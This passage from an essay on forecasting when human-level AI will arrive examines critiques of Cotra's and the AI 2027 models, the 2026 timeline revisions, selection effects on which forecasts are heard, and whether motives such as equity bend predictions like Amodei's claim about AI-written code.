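A reader of Astral Codex Ten also suggested that if Cotra had used a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other inputs to keep the final date sounding reasonable. Alexander, who wrote the retrospective, replied that only one relevant study existed at the time, which left little room to choose. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update made about five changes that brought the date forward, and none was simply a higher estimate of algorithmic progress. These changes show that reasonable choices could have given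 an earlier date in 2020, though they don't show that Cotra chose inputs to get a later one.

The model was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had noted that it treated important inputs, including algorithmic efficiency, as single values instead of ranges. In the trillion-fold example, letting annual efficiency gains vary between 1.3-fold and threefold would alone have moved the date by more than eight years.

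### The model behind *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* came with a model that used time horizons to forecast when AI would match a company's best coders. In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

Much of the critique concerns a "superexponential" curve, to which the forecasters assigned about 40% probability. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the total time is d + 0.9d + 0.81d and so on, which never exceeds 10d. The model's initial doubling time was 4.5 months, so the predicted time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

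That limit doesn't depend on the starting point or the requirement. When someone running the code cut the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

As titotal acknowledges, a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years. But METR had only 11 data points, too few to show what kind of acceleration to expect, if any. To demonstrate this, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

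The authors had also published a graph that their forecasting model didn't produce. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling, while the model used 10%, and it left out the two earliest AI models in METR's data, which made the curve look like a better fit. Some of the authors later plotted new AI models on versions of this graph and presented the results as weak evidence for the forecast. Anyone who saw a new AI model land on the curve could reasonably have thought the forecast was doing well. Lifland agreed that the graph didn't represent the forecasting model.

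In another part of the model, the authors fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, the test of machine learning research. But the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the curve's result, and some of those dates were well outside the range that the curve gave.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They argued that there's no data yet on some of the most important factors, so modelers have to use their judgment or leave them out. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, also thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

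Leaving out acceleration is also a judgment, and it may be a worse one than guessing how large it will be. But when so much of a model comes from its authors' judgment, the simulation mainly shows what their views imply, and its output deserves about as much trust as the authors do.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

The same group later built a replacement, the AI Futures Model, and updated its forecasts several times in 2026. The first two updates were about the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose.

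In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought their dates forward by about a year and a half in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and the required time horizon from three work-years to one. In the worked example, those changes reduce the wait from 60 months to 37. The shorter doubling time, which METR's newer measurements supported, accounts for about 16 of the 23 months saved. The other seven come from the lower requirement, which Kokotajlo changed because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much.

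By August the forecasters had become dissatisfied with time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. It added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The forecasters preferred the uplift method.

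The simple version of the uplift method tracks how often uplift minus one doubles, because an uplift of 1 means no benefit. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

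This method's endpoint is easier to estimate than a time horizon's, but its starting point is harder. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In a survey of Anthropic's staff, the average reported uplift was 4. Starting from 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, while starting from 4 gives September 2027. METR can measure today's time horizon fairly well, but nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to human-level AI.

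| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The authors' ranges differed much more than their medians. Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. These dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make them later.

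### The November surprise

In November the group turned to a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it likely to arrive in 2027.

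The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, although in July Lifland and Kokotajlo had estimated overall progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

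One simple extrapolation used "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, and gave July or September 2027. Another extended the trend in how much faster AI company staff said they were working, and gave mid-2028. A third used Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI had automated, and gave late 2027.

They also kept the existing model but discarded every simulated run without a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median of the remaining runs was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because that implied slower growth.

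This last method deserves less weight than the simple ones because the filtering leaves only a small and unusual fraction of the runs, from a model that had just failed an important test. If the model omits something, such as an unexpected way for AI to speed up research, the remaining runs match November's figure for the wrong reasons and may be badly wrong about 2027. The authors say that the model was wrong and that they haven't worked out why.

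### How much should a forecast move?

Large revisions may be a proper response to evidence or a sign that the earlier forecasts were too confident, and their size alone isn't enough to tell which.

Suppose a researcher gives AI a 30% chance of automating AI research by 2028 and is waiting for an important report. She thinks there's a 40% chance that the report will be striking, which would raise her forecast to 60%, and a 60% chance that it will be dull, which would lower it to 10%. Her average forecast after the report is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, the same as today. If that average were 40%, she should already be forecasting 40%. The report will move her forecast by 20 or 30 percentage points, but the change she expects on average is zero.

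A well-formed forecast of the probability that an event will happen by a fixed date may change a lot, but it shouldn't change in a predictable direction. The median date for the event, however, tends to move later as long as the event hasn't happened, because the earliest possible dates have passed.

Kokotajlo's forecasts haven't moved in an obviously predictable direction. His median for automated coding went from about 2028 in April 2025 to late 2029 by January 2026, then moved earlier again. The group's updates in April, August and November 2026 were all towards earlier dates, but three updates in random directions would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

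There's better evidence that the model's distribution was too narrow. An outcome with less than a 4% chance can happen by bad luck, especially if a model makes many predictions. But a wider distribution could have given the same outcome a 15% chance, which is nearly four times as high. Someone who started out thinking the two distributions were equally likely to be right should now be about 79% confident in the wider one.

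That somewhat overstates the case, because the 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure were near 1.3, the model's error would be much smaller.

The group's forecasts of dates were less overconfident. Kokotajlo and Halstead had both given a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027, so their ranges included an early arrival. The model failed most clearly at predicting how much AI would already be speeding up research.

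A third explanation, from Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is that many forecasters should have updated months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress all along, and Mowshowitz asks what people had expected METR to find at Anthropic. If that's right, the November revision was partly predictable, and forecasters had underused public evidence. But this is easier to say after the report than before it, and outsiders had good reason to discount the companies' claims about themselves.

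Mowshowitz also thinks some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says that plans should work whether or not it arrives that year. This seems sensible, because Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved by about 18 months between January and April. A researcher starting a two-year project should expect the forecast dates it was based on to move by a year or more before it ends.

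### Why a good year on benchmarks doesn't confirm the date

Two forecasters could both expect time horizons to double every four months but disagree about the time horizon AI needs to automate coding. One might think it is a month and a half, and the other ten years. Both would predict that time horizons will grow eightfold in the next year. If that happened, both would be right, but their dates for automated coding would still be 25 months apart.

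A slower year would require both to move their dates later. But no result on this benchmark can show which of them is right about the time horizon needed to automate coding until AI either automates it or reaches the shorter horizon and clearly fails to. This may help explain why forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-run views in the 2022 tournament.

Benchmarks also differ from real work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be only about four times longer. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

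At a four-month doubling time, growth by a factor of 20 takes about 17 months, and growth by a factor of two or three takes four to six. If the smaller estimate is right and the gap isn't growing, the forecast date is only modestly later for the companies' own tasks than for METR's. But these are all software tasks, and a researcher who cares about all human work also needs to know about managing people, caring for patients and running experiments, where the gap could be much larger.

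Differences in the required time horizon can't explain the largest disagreements. In a 2023 debate, *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. All three had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would double 108 times in the 36 years between Kokotajlo's median and Erdil's, and no plausible requirement is 2¹⁰⁸ times longer than another. Someone with Erdil's view must expect the trend to slow sharply, or think that time horizons leave out most of what matters for replacing workers.

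A good benchmark record can't rule out the second possibility, which is also central to Erdil's disagreement with Lifland. A safety researcher choosing between their timelines would learn more by asking each of them what AI with a one-year time horizon would still be unable to do, and checking those claims as AI approaches that horizon.

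## How selection shapes who forecasts and which forecasts are remembered

Many AI safety researchers chose the field because they already thought powerful AI might come soon, so a researcher who asks colleagues when human-level AI will arrive isn't asking a random sample of well-informed people. The forecasts that people publish and remember aren't a random sample either. These are selection effects, which arise when what people think or say affects whether we hear from them. Selection effects can make a group's forecasts wrong even if every member reasons well.

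### Who joins the field

Suppose everyone estimates the date of human-level AI, and each estimate is the true date plus a random error with a standard deviation of five years. If the 5% of people with the earliest dates join the field, their dates are all at least eight years too early, and about ten years too early on average. They also agree with each other more than the public does, since the standard deviation of their dates is less than two years.

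The real effect should be smaller, because people join for many reasons. If the correlation between someone's error and their inclination to join is 0.3, the average error falls to about three years. People also keep learning after they join, and the error halves if they give equal weight to their first impression and to new, unbiased evidence.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* looked for this effect in public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organization. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median researcher in the rest of AI. AI researchers seemed to expect it sooner than people outside the field, though those samples were small. Of the 41 statements in the collection since 2000, 29 came from AI or AGI researchers, so any bias they had would strongly affect the average.

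However, the same gap would appear if insiders knew more. People who study AI trends closely might come to expect AI sooner and join the field because of what they learned. Insiders would still give earlier dates than outsiders, but the outsiders would be wrong. Grace and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting views about risk. Among respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. Thinking about these impacts may have made respondents more worried, or those who were already worried may have chosen to think about them more.

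Comparing forecasts with outcomes can help distinguish the two explanations. If random error decided who joined, insiders should usually expect progress too soon. But since 2022 AI researchers have mostly expected progress later than it came, and Todd found that superforecasters and the public expected it later still. The safety community has erred in both directions. Moving AI researchers' dates later to correct for their presumed optimism would probably have made recent forecasts worse.

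This reply is good on the pace of progress but weaker on the date of human-level AI. People who joined the field might be right about how fast time horizons will grow, but they may also have happened to think that human-level AI doesn't require very long horizons. No outcome has tested that belief yet. Forecasts that people recorded before joining would help, along with forecasts from similar people who considered joining and decided not to.

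### Who hears the whole argument

People can also drop out partway through hearing the case for a claim. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes economist Philip Trammell's model of this. In the model, how convincing an argument seems to someone depends on its true strength plus a random error. People who find the first argument unconvincing stop listening, so only the others hear the second one.

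Suppose the case for imminent AI has five steps, each person who hears a step has an 80% chance of accepting it, and only those who accept it go on to hear the next. Out of 1,000 people, about 410 hear the fifth step and 328 accept it. Four-fifths of the people who have heard the whole case believe it, but if all 1,000 had to hear the whole case, only about a third would accept every step. The 672 skeptics drop out at different steps, and each rejects a step that most people who heard it accept.

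A good test would be to have randomly chosen people hear all the arguments. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was somewhat like this, because it recruited superforecasters for their accuracy rather than their interest in AI and had them debate experts for months. The experts mostly failed to change the superforecasters' minds about long-run risks, which fits Trammell's model. But the experts, who had chosen to work on the subject, underestimated near-term AI progress by less than the superforecasters did.

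Raemon, a reader of the post, replied that it matters how *well* critics have engaged with the arguments. Over four years Raemon became more worried about AI, partly from reading critics' replies, many of which didn't seem to address the main points. That's a sensible way to learn from disagreement, though people who already accept an argument may be too quick to decide that a critic has missed the point.

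### Who answers surveys

Surveys avoid some of this because the organizers decide whom to invite. But only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. If people with short timelines were more likely to answer, the results would be skewed toward early dates.

The organizers found little sign of this. AI Impacts reports that only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. According to Grace and colleagues, 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Even if all of them gave dates earlier than the median, removing them would move the median only to what is now the 54th percentile.

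One difference AI Impacts did find makes the survey's dates too late. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others. If they made up half of those invited, they would be 42% of respondents, and correcting for this would make the average date about a year earlier.

These checks can't rule out a larger bias, because nobody knows what the other 85% think. The organizers could find out by paying a small random sample of them enough that nearly all would answer. The AI Digest survey was more vulnerable to this problem because AI Digest recruited participants mostly through X and its own newsletter.

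### Whose predictions end up on lists

Selection is a bigger problem for lists of notable predictions than for surveys, because the lists include only people who have already made predictions. In 2024 a researcher reviewing forecasts of transformative AI searched for predictions by a list of well-known people. Many hadn't made any, and the predictions the researcher found leaned heavily towards short timelines. The researcher, who was new to the safety community, suspected this was partly because newcomers tend to hear first about the people who are especially worried about AI in the near future.

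To compensate, the researcher looked for skeptics and added the economist Robin Hanson, partly because Hanson had given rough numbers. A reader noted that skeptics seldom give numbers. Stefan Schubert has pointed out that people who think AI is less important also participate less in debates about it. Adding skeptics makes a list more balanced, but its average then depends on how many the compiler chooses to add.

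AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, first published in 2015, gives an example of how later forecasts go unrecorded. Ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so their dates will end up on lists of predictions. The others may not mention AI at all.

People who compile forecasts can also record only one side of a disagreement. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The MIRI collection counted this as a prediction by Kurzweil, who said yes, but not as one by Kapor, who said no.

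AI Impacts estimated the combined size of these biases by comparing public statements with surveys. The median date from public statements was earlier, but by less than a decade. The estimate is very rough and predates the recent boom, but a bias of that size wouldn't explain most of the gap between a forecast of human-level AI in 2028 and one of 2050.

### Which forecasters become famous

If 1,000 people each make ten predictions by tossing a coin, about 11 of them will get nine or more right (1,000 × 11/1,024). Those 11 may become famous, and few people will hear about the other 989. If the 11 then make ten more predictions each, they'll average five right.

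Luck can explain even more of a forecaster's success when the predictions all depend on the same thing, such as whether AI progress is fast or slow. A long record is therefore much better evidence of skill if it covers different subjects. Specific predictions are also harder to get right by luck than yes-or-no ones.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, which Collier calls "frighteningly accurate", is probably the best candidate for a forecasting record that luck can't explain. Luck could explain some of the details. His figure for the largest training run of 2024 may have been within a factor of two, but someone guessing at random across a 10,000-fold range would get that close about 15% of the time. The sequence of developments he foresaw is harder to explain by luck, because too few people wrote anything similar in 2021 for his essay to be the best of 1,000 attempts. But he credits luck for the exact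 years, which a researcher would need for planning.

Ajeya Cotra's record is long too, but more mixed. Cotra's near-term forecasts have held up fairly well, although third place in the AI Digest survey isn't much evidence alone, because someone would have placed third even if only luck separated the forecasters. Many people now think the date for transformative AI from Cotra's 2020 model is too late. This record is a reason to trust Cotra more on the next year of progress than on when transformative AI will arrive.

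Most other well-known forecasters are hard to assess because nobody has collected everything they predicted. Miessler, in *Everything I've Said About AI Since 2016*, admits that choosing which predictions to include and grading them himself both inflate his score. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, describes an earlier review of futurists, including respected ones such as Kurzweil, which found that their predictions were generally wrong and poorly reasoned. A fair test would mean choosing the forecasters first, then grading every prediction they had made.

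Choosing predictions because they are famous can make forecasters look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI". By mid-August 2026, it had settled five of its 12 forecasts and judged only one correct. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

This seems to contradict Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated AI, but the two collections contain different kinds of prediction. Most of the forecasts Todd compared came from surveys and panels, whose members answer the same questions whether or not their views are exciting. The ledger's predictions became famous largely because they were bold, and bold predictions often fail.

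The ledger's verdicts also depend on how it words each prediction. It counts deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists as a failure because the number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton had said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, which is different from saying they would lose their jobs. The one success is Yudkowsky's prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, though he had put the chance at 16% or more without saying it was likely.

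### Which questions have been settled

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster predicts when each of 100 events will happen. Each event has a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and the chance is the same each year until it does. After two years, about 13 of the events will have happened, all of them well before the forecaster's median date. Someone who looked only at those 13 would conclude that the forecaster always expects progress too late.

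The July 2021 analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had this problem. Of the 41 questions it covered that asked for a date, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd's median forecast. The crowd had given five of those six less than a 25% chance of resolving so early. This looks like strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI.

The author corrected for this by including the unresolved questions. For all 41 questions, the author checked what probability the crowd had given to the event happening by the time of the analysis.

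| Crowd's probability that it would have happened by then | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

The crowd's forecasts for the first 11 questions imply that at least 5.75 of the events should have happened, but only four did. So the crowd may have expected progress slightly too soon. This is weak evidence, partly because commenters on one of the unresolved questions suggested that it should have resolved, which would raise the count to five.

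Questions with a fixed deadline mostly avoid this problem, because they get an answer whether or not the event happens. The analysis included 41 questions about whether something would happen by a certain date, usually within a few months. The median forecasts implied that about 17 of the events would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been only 2.5%. But progress in AI affects many questions at once, so the result is less surprising than that.

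Another 16 questions asked for a number. Progress was faster than the crowd expected on half of them and slower on the other half. Only two results fell within the middle half of the crowd's distribution, when about eight should have. The crowd was much too confident on these questions, but it didn't consistently overestimate or underestimate progress.

Someone also has to resolve the questions. A person who had written many of the overdue questions said up to 40 would be resolved within weeks, but eighteen months later this still hadn't happened.

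The choice of questions can also affect the result. Open Philanthropy (2023) analyzed a later Metaculus tournament that it had commissioned, in which 69 of 111 questions had resolved. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, so they had little to do with AI. If the tournament had included only benchmark questions, the same forecasters would have seemed to underestimate AI progress.

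Early resolution doesn't explain all of the recent evidence that forecasters expect progress too late. Counting all 32 tasks, finished or not, still suggests that the AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected progress too late.

### Being right that AI would matter

Matthews (2026) argues in *The AI people have been right a lot* that the safety community's record is a reason to trust it much more. In 2015, he went to an effective altruism conference and was surprised by how much of the discussion was about AI risk. He wrote an article for Vox worrying that a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from helping poor people and animals. He now thinks he was clearly wrong. People he met at the conference later co-founded Anthropic, started Redwood Research and shaped the personality of Anthropic's model Claude.

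Matthews writes that these people shared "an openness to the idea that AI could prove hugely important", though he doesn't claim they agreed about when advanced AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. They also thought AI would probably improve quickly and was worth building a career around. Matthews had doubted this partly because mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers weren't preparing for it. He now thinks those groups were worse at predicting the future than he had assumed, or less interested in trying.

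He also mentions more specific successes. *Situational Awareness*, for example, a 2024 report by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026. When Matthews wrote, the total was on track for $650–700 billion. Matthews discloses that he now works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded a lot of AI safety work.

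Selection weakens this argument. Matthews says he doesn't remember everyone he met in 2015, and the people he names all became influential. Anyone there who made a worse bet would be easier to forget. He also chose the community after seeing how things turned out. He mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as an example of such speculation going badly wrong. If AI progress had stalled in 2016, people might now cite the safety community as a cautionary example too.

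Being open to large changes turned out much better than dismissing them. Suppose that in 2015 an open-minded person gave a 30% chance that AI would be one of the world's most important issues by 2026, and a dismissive person gave 2%. The outcome favors the open-minded person by 15 to 1. The outcome doesn't help us choose between two open-minded people who both said 30%, even if one expected human-level AI in 2028 and the other in 2060. Yudkowsky was worried about advanced AI long before most people, but his early predictions of when it would arrive were much too soon.

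Matthews's change of mind is fairly modest. In 2015 he would have dismissed a prediction of 30% annual economic growth, and now he is extremely skeptical but willing to listen. A safety researcher could respond similarly to a colleague who predicts automated AI research in 2027. The community's record is a good reason to hear the colleague's argument, but it gives little reason to prefer 2027 to another colleague's date of 2035.

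## Motives and incentives that could bend forecasts

Motives, unlike selection, can distort the reasoning behind a forecast. People who want a conclusion to be true often check evidence against it more carefully than evidence for it, usually without noticing. This is called motivated reasoning, and people with short timelines and people with long ones have accused each other of it.

### A motive for every error

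| Alleged motive | Pushes timelines | How it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of one's work | Shorter | Work on AI risk matters more if powerful AI is close |
| Funding | Shorter | Donors give more to urgent problems |
| Status within the group | Shorter | Colleagues may take short timelines as a sign of seriousness |
| Equity in an AI company | Shorter | Investors pay more for technology that seems to be improving fast |
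| Fear | Shorter | Frightened people look for signs of danger and find them |
| Respectability | Longer | A cautious date sounds more sober to officials and academics |
| Avoiding ridicule | Longer | People remember a failed prediction of imminent AI |
| Wish for time | Longer | People want to finish their research, raise children or just go on living |

Some of these motives could also have the opposite effect. A company that fears regulation has a reason to make dangerous AI seem far away, and a frightened person may avoid the subject.

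One person can also have motives to forecast AI both sooner and later. Some critics suspect that Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* to scare people. But in the comments on Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Kokotajlo said that he had honestly expected AI that soon, and that his timelines had since lengthened by about a year, which had been "really nice, psychologically".

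With so many possible motives, critics can explain almost any mistake after the fact. Perhaps the AI researchers who expected open math problems to last until 2054 wanted to sound respectable, and perhaps *AI 2027* reflected fear. If critics can find a plausible motive for 95% of forecasts that were too fast and 95% of those too slow, finding one is no evidence that it caused the error.

A biased forecaster can also be more accurate than an unbiased one. If caution makes nearly everyone expect progress too late, someone whose shares in an AI company lead them to expect it a little sooner may be the most accurate.

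### What a motive should predict

If a motive affects forecasts, people who have it should err in the direction it favors more than similar people who don't. Similar people are hard to find. Suppose employees with shares in an AI company expect AI to pass some test in six months, outsiders expect it to take 18, and it takes 12, so both groups are off by six months. The employees' shares could explain the gap between the two forecasts, but so could the outsiders' caution, or the unreleased models that only the employees have seen.

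Better comparisons would involve people with roughly the same knowledge, such as employees who own many shares and colleagues who own few, or the same people before and after they receive shares. Employees could also forecast progress at both their own company and a rival. Owning shares should make them more bullish about their own company than about the rival, while a general belief in fast progress should make them equally bullish about both.

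If individual errors have a standard deviation of 18 months, such a test needs 72 independent forecasts from each group to detect a six-month bias at two standard errors (8 × 18² / 6²). Company leaders have probably made far fewer clear, dated predictions than that, so for now the evidence consists of individual cases.

### Amodei's prediction about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't limit this to Anthropic. Six months later, ITPro concluded in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* that the 90% prediction hadn't come true across the industry.

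Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked a more charitable reading of Amodei's prediction, in which it covered only Anthropic. About seven months after the prediction, AI was writing roughly 50% of the code merged into the company's shared code base, although a minority of teams had reached 90%. Including single-use scripts might have brought the figure closer to 90%.

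According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Anthropic later reported in an amended filing for its public share sale that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. That was 18 months after the prediction, but the share could have passed 90% much earlier. The prediction therefore took between seven and 18 months to come true at Anthropic, instead of three to six. This is close to Todd's rule that what company leaders predict for six months ahead usually takes six to 18.

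There's no comparable figure for code in general. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returned to the prediction after a year. The writer had expected it to look laughable, but guessed that AI might well be generating 90% or more of new lines by then. Anthropic's own share is a poor guide to other companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes the company as "at the frontier of AI adoption", and reports that by August AI agents were working six hours there for every hour that employees worked.

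Even at Anthropic, AI could write 90% of the code without replacing any of the code that engineers used to write. According to the same filing, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If an engineer still wrote as much by hand as the entire 2024 average, that would be only about 2% of the total, and AI could write the other 98%.

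Redwood Research had guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader disagreed, arguing that developers at good companies are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge. The reader would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold.

Amodei's forecast was too fast, as we would expect if his equity had influenced it. His later statements about the present are stronger evidence of a slant, because inside knowledge can justify an unusual forecast but not overstating a number that his own company was in the best position to know. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. About a month later he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff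 pressed him, he added that this was true on many teams but not uniformly.

Redwood Research thinks Amodei had only a vague idea of the figure and expressed it misleadingly. It was more worried that he wouldn't admit a mistake than about the aggressive prediction itself. It recommends trusting Anthropic's precise official statements over his offhand remarks. Anthropic expects powerful AI by early 2027, which is the next prediction to check.

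Journalists also made the forecast sound bolder. Amodei had said AI "may" be writing essentially all code in a year, but a caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) presented this as a flat prediction. Scoring the caption instead of his statement would overstate his error.

People with no AI to sell also expect change too soon. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of business respondents surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount, but only 14% reported reductions a year later. Most of them presumably work for companies that buy AI. They misjudged adoption rather than capability, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a forecast can be too fast without an equity motive.

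Dario Amodei doesn't always promote his industry. Constantin (2026) reports that weeks before Anthropic's expected listing, Amodei said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered on their promises.

A safety researcher can adjust for leaders' optimism without knowing what causes it. Todd's rule comes from comparing predictions with outcomes, so it already includes whatever effect the leaders' shares have on their forecasts. Discounting those forecasts again because of the leaders' motives would count the same bias twice.

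### What Anthropic's staff expect by 2030

Like leaders, employees who own shares can gain or lose a lot of money depending on how fast investors think AI will improve. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, and that its value later fell towards $1 trillion.

For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked Anthropic's staff and US adults mostly the same questions. Ninety-one percent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now, but only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs.

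These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. If every employee thought the discovery 60% likely and every other adult thought it 45% likely, 100% of employees and 0% of other adults could answer yes to a yes-or-no question about it. The two groups' confidence may therefore differ by much less than the gap between 91% and 39%.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that it surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults in August 2026, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. The researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to estimate US growth in 2030. The median was 17.1% for employees and 5.4% for the public. Most of the public own no Anthropic shares, yet even their answers imply growth around twice the usual rate.

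The researchers think staff and other adults differ mainly in their experience of AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other adults said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong. This is slight evidence against the idea that staff just said what suited the company, since a company selling AI to employers would rather not associate it with unemployment.

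But the survey can't separate the effect of experience from that of motive, because the people who use the best models most also own the shares. Staff may also have picked up their expectations from Amodei. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account of how his essays, memos and twice-monthly talks have shaped a common set of beliefs at the company.

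AI experts outside Anthropic also expect much faster change than the public does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. Some of those experts have financial interests too. Still, if expertise alone can produce a gap this wide, a wide gap between Anthropic's employees and the public is weak evidence that equity is distorting the employees' judgment.

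### Valentine's test for 2028

Perhaps the most detailed account of a motive within the safety community is a June 2025 post about fear by Valentine, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking and had close ties to AI safety. Valentine later came to see fear of the world's end as a personal addiction. In the post, Valentine accepts that AI is a real danger and that much of the reasoning about it is sound, but criticizes the desperate tone and suspects it has another source.

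In Valentine's account, some people carry distress from infancy, before they had words or concepts for it. A baby in distress can only cry until someone holds it. An adult with the same buried distress may express it by describing the world as horrifying. When others agree, it feels a little like being heard, but it doesn't bring comfort, so the descriptions have to get worse. A group of such people will keep agreeing that doom is closer.

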